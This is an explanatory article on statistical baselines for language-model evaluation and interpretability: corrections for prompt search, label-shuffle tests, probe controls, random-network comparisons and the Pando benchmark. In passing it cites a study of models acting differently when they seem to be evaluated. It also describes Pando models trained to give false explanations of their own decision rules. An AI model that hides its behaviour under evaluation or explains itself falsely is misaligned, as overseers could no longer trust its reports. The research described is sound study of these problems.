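A test against chance assumes that nobody picked the prompt for its score, but researchers often try many prompts on the same items and report the best. If a model guesses under ten prompts, its best score on a 100-item test will be 0.53 or higher 97.5% of the time, compared with 31% for a single prompt.

Researchers should therefore compare the best of t tries with the best of t guessers. A try is any result they would have reported if it had come out highest, whether they varied the prompt, the probe layer, the seed or the answer format. Ten prompts with three seeds each make 30 tries if they report the best run. If they report the average over all 30 runs, they have selected nothing and need no correction.

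### The maximum random baseline

Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right, which follows from the binomial distribution. The best of t independent guessers has at most k right only if every one of them does, and that has probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best guesser has exactly k right is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. Multiplying each k by its probability, adding up from k = 0 to n and dividing by n gives the expected best accuracy:

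(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ].

Yauney and Mimno call this the maximum random baseline. Take two guessers and four items. The probabilities that one guesser gets at most 0, 1, 2 or 3 items right are 1/16, 5/16, 11/16 and 15/16. Squaring these gives the probabilities that the better of the two gets at most that many right. The better score therefore averages 2.55 out of 4, an accuracy of 0.64. With one guesser (t = 1), the formula gives the usual 0.5.

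For larger tests, the baseline is close to 0.5 + c × 0.5/√n, where c is the average maximum of t draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of c is 1.54 for ten tries and 2.75 for 200. Ten tries on 100 items therefore give 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.577. The exact sum gives the same value, though the paper has 0.575. Yauney and Mimno provide a Python package, `max-random-baseline`, that calculates the baseline.

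The probability that the best of t guessers gets at least k right is

1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ.

For a single try, 1 − F(k − 1) is the ordinary one-sided p-value p, so the tail probability for t tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. For 530 right answers out of 1,000, p is 0.031. If that score was the best of ten tries, the tail probability is 1 − 0.969¹⁰ = 0.27.

| Test items | Tries | Average best score of guessers | Lowest best score with a tail probability of 0.05 or less |
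|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.500 | 59 right |
| 100 | 10 | 0.577 | 64 right |
| 100 | 200 | 0.636 | 68 right |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 527 right |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.524 | 542 right |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.543 | 556 right |

Most of the increase in the baseline comes from the first few tries. On 100 items, going from one try to ten raises it by 7.7 points, and going from ten to 200 raises it by another 5.9.

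### Beating the baseline is not a significance test

The maximum random baseline is the average best score from guessing, so random searches often exceed it. On 1,000 items, the baseline for ten guessers is 0.524, but the best of them gets 530 or more right in more than a quarter of searches. On 100 items, the baseline is 0.577, and the best of ten guessers gets 58 or more right in half of all searches. A best score below the baseline is a good reason to doubt that the model does better than guessing, but a claim that it does needs to meet the stricter threshold in the last column of the table.

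The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which ten rewordings of one prompt usually aren't. On a two-answer test, prompts that give the same answer are both right or both wrong. When the model is guessing, the correlation between two prompts' marks is therefore the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If every pair of prompts agrees on 75% of the items, the correlation is 0.5. With ten such prompts, the average best score on 100 items falls from 0.577 to about 0.554, and the chance that the best prompt gets at least 530 of 1,000 items right falls from 0.27 to about 0.17. Ten prompts that always produce the same answers amount to one try, so the chance falls to 0.03. For positively correlated prompts, the formula therefore makes false positives rarer than intended but misses some real abilities.

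It can also be too lenient. If an optimiser rewrites the prompt using the items a model got wrong, the new prompt may contain hints to their answers. The tries are then no longer guesses about the items, and no value of t corrects for that.

#### How much of the winner's lead is real

The best of several prompts may be better than the others as well as luckier. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this mixture for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. (The winner's curse is the tendency of a selected winner to do worse afterwards.) Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e that of the independent errors in measuring them. On average, a share

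s²/(s² + e²)

of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, if both follow normal distributions.

Suppose the true accuracies of ten prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points. On 100 items, the measurement error is about 5 points, so real differences between prompts account for 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, of the variance in measured accuracy. The prompt that scores highest will lead the average prompt by about 8.3 points, but only 1.1 of those points will remain on new items. With 1,000 items, the measured lead shrinks to 3.9 points, but 2.4 of them are real, so the larger test finds a better prompt.

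### Evidence from prompt searches

Yauney and Mimno tested their baseline on models that are now old and small, including Llama-2, OLMo and Falcon, all with about 7 billion parameters. For each combination of model, task and number of demonstrations, they drew 200 demonstration sets and kept the best score. This score was better than ordinary guessing in 255 of the 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it was no better than the expected best of 200 guessers. With uncompressed model weights, the share was 16%.

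Four of the 16 tasks, the ones the models understood least, accounted for 44 of the 56 failures. Moving from one demonstration to four reduced the share of failures from 26% to 15% among base models, but only from 28% to 23% among models trained to follow instructions.

The correction matters less when models score well above chance or few alternatives are tried. Yauney and Mimno applied it to published results from Mizrahi and colleagues, who tried ten rewordings of each instruction on a set of harder tasks. Only 5 of the 152 results above chance fell below the new baseline. In results from Sclar and colleagues, who tried 320 formats on tasks with 1,000 items, 5 of the 51 results above chance fell below it.

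#### Predicting held-out scores

A second experiment tested whether the baseline predicts performance on new items. Yauney and Mimno randomly split each task 100 times into a validation set with 75% of the items and a test set with the rest. They chose the prompt that scored best of 200 on the validation set, then used two rules to predict whether its test score would be above chance. One rule predicted that it would be if the validation score exceeded the standard baseline, and the other if it exceeded the maximum baseline.

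| | Standard baseline | Maximum baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 82% | 79% |
| Successes among prompts predicted to succeed | 81% | 92% |
| Share of all successes predicted | 98% | 79% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The standard baseline made more correct predictions than the maximum baseline, both overall and for four of the six models. But 73% of the chosen prompts succeeded, so a rule that nearly always predicts success will be right most of the time. The maximum baseline had the higher AUROC, which equals balanced accuracy when predictions are yes or no. It still scored lower on several individual tasks, most clearly on one about interpreting symbols (0.50 against 0.78).

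The outcome they predicted was itself noisy. A 200-item task leaves 50 items for the test set. Guessing gives an accuracy above 0.5 on 50 two-answer items 44% of the time, so some of the "successes" were luck.

When the researchers ranked the prompts by tail probability instead of applying a cut-off, both baselines gave an AUROC of 0.90. The two rankings were identical because 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ rises whenever p does. The result suggests that the tail probability is more useful than the average, because it retains how far a score lies above or below the baseline.

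Yauney and Mimno advise against using the test set if the best prompt doesn't beat the maximum baseline. This protects a test set that many people share, but in their experiment it would have discarded a fifth of the prompts that succeeded on the test set. There is less reason to be so strict with a private test set that will be used only once.

#### Newer models

Later work measured the same inflation without this baseline. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt in response to a model's mistakes and returns the version with the best validation score. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model, and checked every returned prompt on 600 held-out items. With 16 validation items, the validation gain on a question-sorting task was 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On a task about bank customers' requests, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was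 1.2. On school mathematics, the validation score rose by 6.2 points, but the returned prompt scored 0.9 points lower than the original on the held-out items. With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

In their pre-registered experiment with older Qwen2.5 models, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. None of these tasks has two answers, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a yes-or-no test, but the gap should still shrink as the number of items grows.

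Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found smaller errors with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The best candidate's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and the search method. They compared it with the performance of a rule that spreads its choice over several candidates, so some of the difference comes from the rule and not from luck. Errors of this size can still reverse a conclusion. With random search on the mathematics questions, using the best score to judge whether tuning had helped led to the right conclusion in only 21 of 44 cases. An overstatement of 3 points would also make a model that is guessing appear to score 0.53.

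### Confirming the winner on fresh items

The simplest alternative to correcting for a search is to choose the best prompt on one set of items and score it once on another. Because the second set played no part in the choice, the ordinary binomial test is valid however many prompts were tried, and the new score is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's accuracy.

Holding items back reduces power. Suppose one of ten prompts has a true accuracy of 0.56, the model guesses independently under the other nine, and 1,000 items are available. If researchers test every prompt on all 1,000 items and require at least 542 right answers, the good prompt passes 88% of the time. If they choose the best prompt on 500 items and test it on the other 500, the good prompt is chosen about 85% of the time and then passes about 85% of the time, so the overall power is 72%. A correction is therefore better when the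 number of tries is small and known, while fresh items are better when the search was long, adaptive or badly documented, or when readers need an accurate estimate of the score.

The score from a single split also depends on which items land in which half. On the law questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the score from a single held-out half was on average further from the reference value than the naive best score, although its errors were less consistently upward. Averaging over ten random splits reduced the errors, though all ten draw on the same pool of items.

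Hu and Tang recommend a small audit set. In loops that selected instructions using 16 items, they scored the original and final instructions on 64 items the loop had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An audit of 64 items is enough to show that a claimed 20-point gain isn't real, but too small to confirm an accuracy of 0.53, because the standard error near chance is 6 points.

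Resampling the selection set does not replace testing on new items. *ESPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts, chooses among about ten candidates on 30 items and describes this as a multiple-testing problem. It draws 20 bootstrap samples from the 30 items and keeps the candidate that wins most often. This guards against a winner that depends on one or two items. But a candidate that was lucky on the 30 items will tend to be lucky on samples of them too, and the best of ten guessers on 30 two-answer items has an average accuracy of 0.64. Cross-validation has a similar limit. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that a fixed model usually gives an item the same answer in every fold, so nested cross-validation helps less than it does with models retrained for each fold.

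### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For ten tries, the best p-value has to be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, or equivalently, ten times the best p-value has to be below 0.05. If the best of ten tries is 530 out of 1,000, ten times its p-value is 0.31, slightly more than the 0.27 from the exact formula. The two are close when p-values are small. Bonferroni's advantage is that it holds for any dependence between the tries, and it can combine tests with different numbers of items or different measures.

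*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into code, ran 20 such tests, so its significance threshold was 0.05/20 = 0.0025. One result passed, with a p-value of 0.00125. Two others, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.035, did not pass but would have counted as significant if tested alone.

The Holm correction works through the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here, 0.00125 passes and 0.028 fails against 0.0026, so Holm gives the same result as Bonferroni. Both methods keep the probability of even one false positive in the group at 5% or less, and Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tests whether models behave differently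 when a prompt suggests they are being evaluated, applies Holm separately to groups of 24 related tests.

Holm's correction has no advantage over Bonferroni's for testing whether the single best prompt beats chance, because its first threshold is the same. It helps researchers who want to know which of several tasks or models are above chance, but the gain is small. In Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong marks, the power to detect the best option was 21.9% with Holm and 21.0% with Bonferroni. Both were stricter than intended, with false positives in 2.3% of simulations instead of 5%, and in only 0.2% with 15 items.

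### Shuffling the labels for the whole search

A label-shuffle test can account for both the search and the correlation between tries. The researchers save the model's answers under all t prompts. In each shuffle, they score every prompt's answers against the same shuffled labels and keep only the best of the t scores. They then compare the real best score with the best scores from the shuffles.

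If ten prompts agree on three quarters of the items, their scores will also rise and fall together under the shuffled labels, so the test accounts for the correlation without anyone having to estimate it. In this example, a best score of 530 out of 1,000 has a p-value of roughly 0.17. When the list of prompts is fixed in advance, the test requires only some extra arithmetic, so it is the best choice for anyone who has kept all the answers.

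An adaptive search is harder to allow for, because each new prompt depends on the earlier scores. With 1,000 shuffles, the researchers would have to run the whole search 1,000 times. Testing the chosen prompt on new items will nearly always take less work.

### Choosing a prompt without test data

All these methods need labelled items beyond the demonstrations. Someone who chooses a four-shot prompt by its score on 200 labelled items has used 204 labels, so the result no longer shows what a model can do with four. Perez, Kiela and Cho, in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), call this "tuned" few-shot learning and ask how well researchers can choose a prompt using the demonstrations alone.

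Perez and colleagues tested two methods for choosing a prompt with five labelled examples. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures how much probability the model gives to the right answer on the fifth, and repeats this for each example in turn. The other method, based on minimum description length, scores how well the model predicts each example when the prompt contains only the examples before it. They tried both on nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3, using 41 kinds of factual question with about 12 candidate prompts each.

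The chosen prompts were only slightly better than random ones. They closed 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best, and their accuracy was 5 to 7 points below the best prompt's. Part of that gap is probably the winner's curse again, since the researchers identified the best prompt by its score on held-out items. The choice was also unreliable, which is more worrying. For most models, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases it lowered accuracy by about 13 points. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently help. On WiC, a two-answer test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, cross-validation beat the average prompt between 38% and 82% of the time, depending on the model.

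These models are old, and newer ones may allow a better choice of prompt. But with any model, five answers marked right or wrong can't distinguish between prompts whose true accuracies differ by a few points. For a claim about four-shot ability near chance, fixing one prompt before testing or averaging over randomly drawn prompts is safer than selecting one on so little data.

### When the number of tries is unknown

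Every correction requires t, and researchers rarely report it. Yauney and Mimno took a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference. Six reported using several prompts. Three said they reported the highest score, and only one of these stated how many times the researchers had used the validation set. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers can rarely work out the maximum random baseline themselves.

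Perez and colleagues ask researchers to report all the prompts they considered, how they chose among them and how many times they ran the final test, ideally once. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), on the use of language models to label text for research, goes further and recommends publishing the full distribution of results across models and prompts. That distribution can be more informative than t alone. If ten prompts score between 0.47 and 0.53 on 1,000 items, the best one looks like the top of a random spread. If all ten score between 0.525 and 0.53, the choice of prompt hardly mattered, and the best score can be treated almost like the result of a single try. A log of all runs makes both reports easy to produce.

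A reader who doesn't know t can calculate how many tries would make a result no longer significant. The tail probability, adjusted for t tries, reaches 0.05 at about t = 0.051/p. For 530 right answers out of 1,000, this is 1.6, so a single unreported second prompt raises the probability to 0.06. A score of 560 out of 1,000 would remain significant for up to about 600 tries.

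## Choosing the comparison for probes and other interpretability tests

A probe can score above 0.5 for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned, even when nobody has searched for the best layer. For example, a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether a film review is positive may rely on traces of words such as "awful", which almost any network would pass along from its input. A score above 0.5 would then be evidence that the activations are associated with the labels, but it would not show that the model works out a review's sentiment or uses it.

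*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in interpretability research, describes this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. For example, researchers find that a linear probe can extract a concept from a network's activations, and then report that the network computes the concept. Different claims need different comparisons:

| Claim | Comparison |
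|---|---|
| The activations contain some information about the labels | The same procedure with shuffled labels |
| The probe found a general pattern and did not just memorise words or names | A control task, in which each word or name gets an arbitrary label |
| The network added something to its input | A probe on the input embeddings, or a simple rule applied to the text |
| Training created the information | Probes on copies of the network with random weights |
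| The model uses the information | An intervention that changes the activations and measures the effect on the output |

A probe may pass one of these comparisons and fail another, so researchers should decide which claim they want to make before they see the scores.

### Shuffled labels and small samples

A label-shuffle test for a probe is slow because the probe has to be refitted on every shuffle. Cross-validated predictions are not independent coin tosses, but treating them as if they were avoids the shuffles. Under that assumption, 59 right answers on 100 items, each held out once, would give a p-value below 0.05.

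This can be too lenient, because in cross-validation every item also helps to train the probes that are tested on other items. For example, suppose 100 items form 50 pairs of near-duplicates, with labels assigned by coin toss, and a classifier gives each held-out item the label of its nearest neighbour. If the two items in a pair have the same label, both predictions are right, and otherwise both are wrong, so the score depends on 50 coin tosses instead of 100. Its standard error is 0.071 rather than 0.050, and it reaches 0.59 or more about 10% of the time rather than 4.4%.

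Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, measured how far cross-validated scores can stray from 50% when there is nothing to learn. They generated 100 data sets of random numbers, divided each into two arbitrary classes, and trained three kinds of classifier on them with ten-fold cross-validation. With fewer than 100 samples, some classifiers scored 70% or more. Repeating the cross-validation 5 or 20 times with new folds hardly reduced the spread, since the new folds still contained the same samples. Holding out one sample at a time widened it. Classifiers trained on small numbers of brain recordings made just before a stimulus also scored well above 50%, although those recordings should contain no information about the stimulus.

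Combrisson and Jerbi published thresholds based on the binomial formula, which agree with the exact test for a single score. For two classes and a 5% significance level, accuracy has to exceed 70% with 20 samples, 62.5% with 40 and 58% with 100. They compared binomial thresholds with thresholds from 10,000 label shuffles. The two were reasonably close, though shuffling gave slightly stricter thresholds for small samples. But their random samples were independent, which favours the binomial formula. They cite Noirhomme and colleagues, who found larger discrepancies below about 100 samples, and they advise checking the formula against a permutation test on at least part of the data.

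The binomial formula also understates the uncertainty in a probe's accuracy. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracies from brain-imaging data with accuracies on large independent test sets. About 5% of the cross-validated accuracies were at least 10 points too high, and about 5% at least 10 points too low. A simulation with 100 samples and a classifier that was right 75% of the time gave similar errors, while the binomial formula gives only 7 points in each direction for that case.

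The formula accounts for chance in the choice of test items but not in the choice of training samples. Training on another 100 samples would have produced a different classifier with a different true accuracy. Real recordings also have correlated errors, because many come from the same person or session. Errors can also be correlated for probes trained on a language model's activations when several prompts share a template or topic.

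Researchers often calculate error bars from the spread of scores across folds. In Varoquaux's simulations, these error bars were at most about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been, because the folds share most of their training data. With small samples, it is also more likely that one of several analysis methods will score well by chance. Varoquaux took brain recordings of a person looking at faces and places and reversed the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. Almost 50 standard variants of the analysis scored between 44% and 52% with data from all 12 sessions, but one variant reached 71% with data from only four.

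### A protocol for 100 items and 8,192 dimensions

A recent experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, shows how to run a label-shuffle test on a small probing data set. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave the model 100 requests that conflicted mildly with values that developers commonly train into their models, such as a request to draft an unkind message. The model responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question and gave a substantive answer to the other 58. The probe had to predict which it would do, using only activations from before the model began its reply. The procedure was as follows:

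1. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt, at every fourth layer. Each recording has 8,192 numbers.
2. Label each reply with the most common verdict of five other language models.
3. Divide the items into five folds with about the same mix of labels. Train a logistic regression on four folds, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test fold once.
4. To choose how strongly to penalise large weights, run a second cross-validation inside the four training folds, so that the test fold has no influence on the choice.
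5. Calculate balanced accuracy, because the classes are unequal in size.
6. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 3 to 5. Do this 200 times for each layer.
7. Add one to the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, and divide by 201 to get the p-value.

Accuracy on the training data would be useless here, because with 8,192 dimensions and about 80 training items, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including shuffled ones.

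The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It levelled off between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, peaking at 0.866. Jalal-Kamali reports that every layer from 4 onwards beat its shuffled scores, so layer 0 apparently did not. Treating the 100 predictions as independent coin tosses would have given layer 0's score a p-value below 0.01, so the shuffles prevented a false or at least premature claim about that layer.

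From layer 16 onwards, the real score beat all 200 shuffled scores, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers requires a p-value of 0.0025, so even a perfect probe would fail it with fewer than 399 shuffles per layer. It is better to repeat the whole search over layers with each set of shuffled labels, as for a search over prompts. In this experiment, the broad plateau of high scores already makes chance success at a single layer an unlikely explanation.

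#### The best layer under shuffled labels

The average shuffled score can be a misleading baseline if researchers report the best layer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect medical statements. They used four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and wrote each statement in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They measured AUROC, which is also 0.5 at chance.

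Probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, close to chance. But their best-layer scores for the 16 combinations of model and style ranged from 0.497 to 0.622, with an average of 0.557. With real labels, the averages for the four models were between 0.71 and 0.77, which leaves little doubt that the activations contain information about correctness.

The choice of baseline would matter more for a weaker probe. A best-layer AUROC of 0.60 is well above 0.488, but two of the 16 shuffled probes scored above 0.60.

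### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A probe can also score above 0.5 by memorising answers. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict whether the person named in a sentence is still alive, and some names occur in both the training and test sentences. The probe can learn the answer for each of these names separately, even if the activations for living people have nothing in common.

A control task measures how much a probe could gain this way. The researchers toss a coin for each name, give the name the resulting label in every sentence where it occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels follow no pattern across names, so the probe can only do better than chance on names it has already seen. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

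Even a small overlap can account for a score of 0.53. If 6% of the test sentences contain a name from the training sentences, a probe that memorises those names and guesses on the rest will score

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53.

The right baseline for this probe is its score of 0.53 on the control task, which gives each name the same label in every sentence. This is like shuffling labels in blocks, where each block contains all the sentences about one person. Shuffling labels sentence by sentence would hide the effect of memorising names. The same name could be labelled "alive" in one sentence and "dead" in another, so memorising it would not help and the average score would be 0.5.

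One set of arbitrary labels gives a noisy baseline, so researchers should repeat the control task with at least 20 sets and compare the real score with the full distribution of control scores. If selectivity is low, they can use a simpler probe, which has less capacity to memorise, or split the data so that no name occurs in both the training and test data. With such a split, the control task has an expected score of 0.5.

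Low selectivity does not prove that the probe memorised the real labels. A flexible probe might memorise arbitrary labels when there is nothing better to learn and still find a general pattern in the real ones. Testing the probe on new names shows more directly whether it memorised the real labels or found a general pattern.

### What the input already contains

A probe may find a pattern that holds for new items but was already obvious in the text. In the medical experiment, another language model rewrote the statements and tended to make the correct answers longer. Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier given only the word count reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten statements, about as high as some of the probes.

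They then repeated the experiment with the original exam answers, for which word count gave only 0.52. The probes still averaged 0.653, so they did not rely on length alone. But the first experiment's advantage over chance, more than 0.2, had clearly overstated how much of the signal had to come from the model.

Jalal-Kamali used a second model to test for the same problem. Ambiguous requests are more likely to lead to clarifying questions, and any competent language model probably represents ambiguity in some form. So Jalal-Kamali trained an identical probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the replies. This probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.866 for the probe on the large model. The large model's probe therefore scored 37 points above chance but only about 14 above a probe on a model that had only read the prompts. The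 paper acknowledges that those 14 points may partly come from the large model representing the same prompts in more detail.

For many properties, researchers can use the model's input embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers that replaces a token before the model's first layer, and it is the same in every context. A probe trained on averaged embeddings shows how well the property can be predicted from the words alone. If it scores 0.57 and a probe at layer 20 scores 0.58, the layers in between have done little to make the property easier to extract.

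### Randomly initialised networks

A probe may do well even when trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study by Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for testing many regions at once.

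*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* produced the same kind of error in a language model, using BERT, an older model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then reduced the activations at each layer to their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with the sentiment of the reviews at p < 0.05. According to the paper, a multiple-comparison correction should remove these correlations, since one test in 20 will pass by luck.

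A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network still gives each word its own set of numbers. If a review contains "awful" several times, its average activations shift in that word's direction, and a probe can learn that reviews shifted this way tend to be negative. In effect, the probe counts words, so it uses real information that comes from the text.

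The paper therefore proposes testing a trained network against many random ones with the same architecture. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks and count how many score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

Suppose a probe on a trained network gets 560 of 1,000 balanced test items right. Its p-value against guessing is below 0.0001. But if probes on 100 random networks average 0.53 accuracy and seven of them score at least 0.56, the p-value against random networks is 8/101, or 0.08. This is strong evidence that the probe beats guessing, but only weak evidence that training contributed to its score.

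#### Results on three probing tasks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three tasks, each with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation. The first task was predicting sentiment from 1,000 IMDb sentences. Probes at every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None differed significantly from the probes on random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

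For the second task, probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over always choosing the most common part of speech. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but many words nearly always have the same one, so a probe can often be right just by recognising the word.

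In the third task, probes used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The score was R², the share of the variation in location that the probe's predictions account for. The embeddings alone scored about 0.45, far better than guessing. Random layers reduced the score to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones at first and about 25 standard deviations higher by the last layer.

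Comparing a probe against a fully random network tests whether training contributed anything at all, including through the embeddings. Keeping the trained embeddings, with the other layers random, isolates the contribution of the later layers. The same probe could pass the first test and fail the second, so researchers should state which one they used.

#### Limits of the random-network test

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result, since a different way of combining the activations might have revealed a larger advantage. The p-value accounts only for variation between random networks. They all processed the same sentences, so a small advantage for the trained network might disappear on new sentences.

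Besides random networks, the paper suggests randomising a single block of layers, using checkpoints from early in training, or rotating the activations at random, which takes especially little compute. Rotation is no use as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe. It preserves every distance and angle, so a logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights will score exactly the same before and after. Rotation is more informative for methods that examine individual neurons.

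The paper considers several objections to its statistical approach. One is that better interpretability methods will make such tests unnecessary. It replies that many recent improvements, including simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. Another is that a network runs one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. The paper does not reject this view, but notes that the evidence would have to rule out the other algorithms that fit equally well. It exempts exploratory work, in which researchers look for hypotheses to test later. That seems reasonable, provided they don't present the exploration as a test.

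### Testing whether the model uses the information

Even if training created the information, the model might not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Jalal-Kamali did this with the clarifying questions. Using half of the 100 requests, he computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activations for requests that received a substantive answer from the average for those that received a clarifying question. He then added multiples of this direction to the activations at layer 40 while the model replied to the other 50 requests. Without any addition, the model asked a clarifying question 40% of the time. Adding the largest positive multiple raised this to 86%, and adding a negative multiple of the same size lowered it to 0%.

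The strongest push was about as large as a typical activation vector at that layer. A change that large might force the model into a behaviour it normally produces in another way, so removing the direction is a better test of what the model does by itself. When Jalal-Kamali removed it at every layer, the number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. When the experiment was repeated with the two halves of the data swapped, the number fell from 23 to 5.

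An intervention needs its own baseline, because almost any damage to a network can alter its behaviour. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies, but the number of clarifying questions fell only from 21 to 19 in one half and stayed at 23 in the other. The effect was therefore specific to the direction found from the data.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, both copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is yes if either of them is yes. Removing either component alone changes nothing, because the other still passes on the input. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. Large networks often have backup routes like this, so a model may still use a component even if removing it has no effect.

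### Measuring what an interpretability tool adds

Some researchers care less about whether an explanation is true than about whether it is useful, for instance for predicting what a model will do. They still need a baseline, and it is usually above 0.5, because someone who watches a model make a few decisions can often predict the next one without looking inside. Prediction is even easier if the model also explains itself honestly. An interpretability tool should get credit only for how much it improves on the predictions people can make without it.

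In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Each case has ten fields, including price, colour and horsepower, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest weren't trained to explain it.

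For each model, an agent made of two larger language models saw ten cases with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. One of the two worked out a rule from the examples, and the other applied it. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The table shows the results for the 240 models without explanation training:

| Information besides the ten examples | Accuracy | Gain |
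|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | +4.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9% | +2.9 |
| The model's own continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | +1.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | −0.1 |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | −0.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | −1.7 |

Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each field would affect the model's preference for yes over no, and RelP assigns relevance to the fields in a related way. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features that people can label, the logit lens translates intermediate activations into words, and circuit tracing maps how features influence one another.

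Agents using circuit tracing were right 73.3% of the time, more than 23 points above 0.5. Agents without any tool did slightly better, so the ten examples alone could account for the entire margin. Without that baseline, the 73.3% could be mistaken for strong evidence that circuit tracing reveals how the models decide.

The printed 90% intervals extend about 2 points on either side of each accuracy. If the agents had worked on separate groups of models, the gain from gradients would be only about 1.5 standard errors, and the gain from RelP about 2.5. A paired comparison would be more precise, because the agents all worked on the same models and examples.

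The size of the gain also depends on how well the baseline uses its information. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and predicts by a vote among them. Without any tool, it scored 77.1%, which RelP exceeded by 2.6 points and gradients by 0.8. On models trained to give false explanations, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are trees, but its score still shows that the language-model agents had not extracted everything from the examples. Some of a tool's gain may therefore come from helping the agents use the examples better.

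Reading the models' explanations was the most accurate method when the explanations were correct, at 81.8% compared with 79.4% for RelP. When the explanations were false, reading them gave 73.1% accuracy, lower than the 75.0% from the examples alone.

#### Gains near chance

On the hardest rules, which depended on four fields, every agent scored between 56% and 61%. Always choosing the majority answer scored about 48% in the two scenarios where the researchers tested it, so the agents' scores are low but above chance. Agents with only the examples scored 57.2%, and agents with RelP scored 60.8%. A program that copied the decision from the most similar example scored 59.0%, more than most of the agents with interpretability tools.

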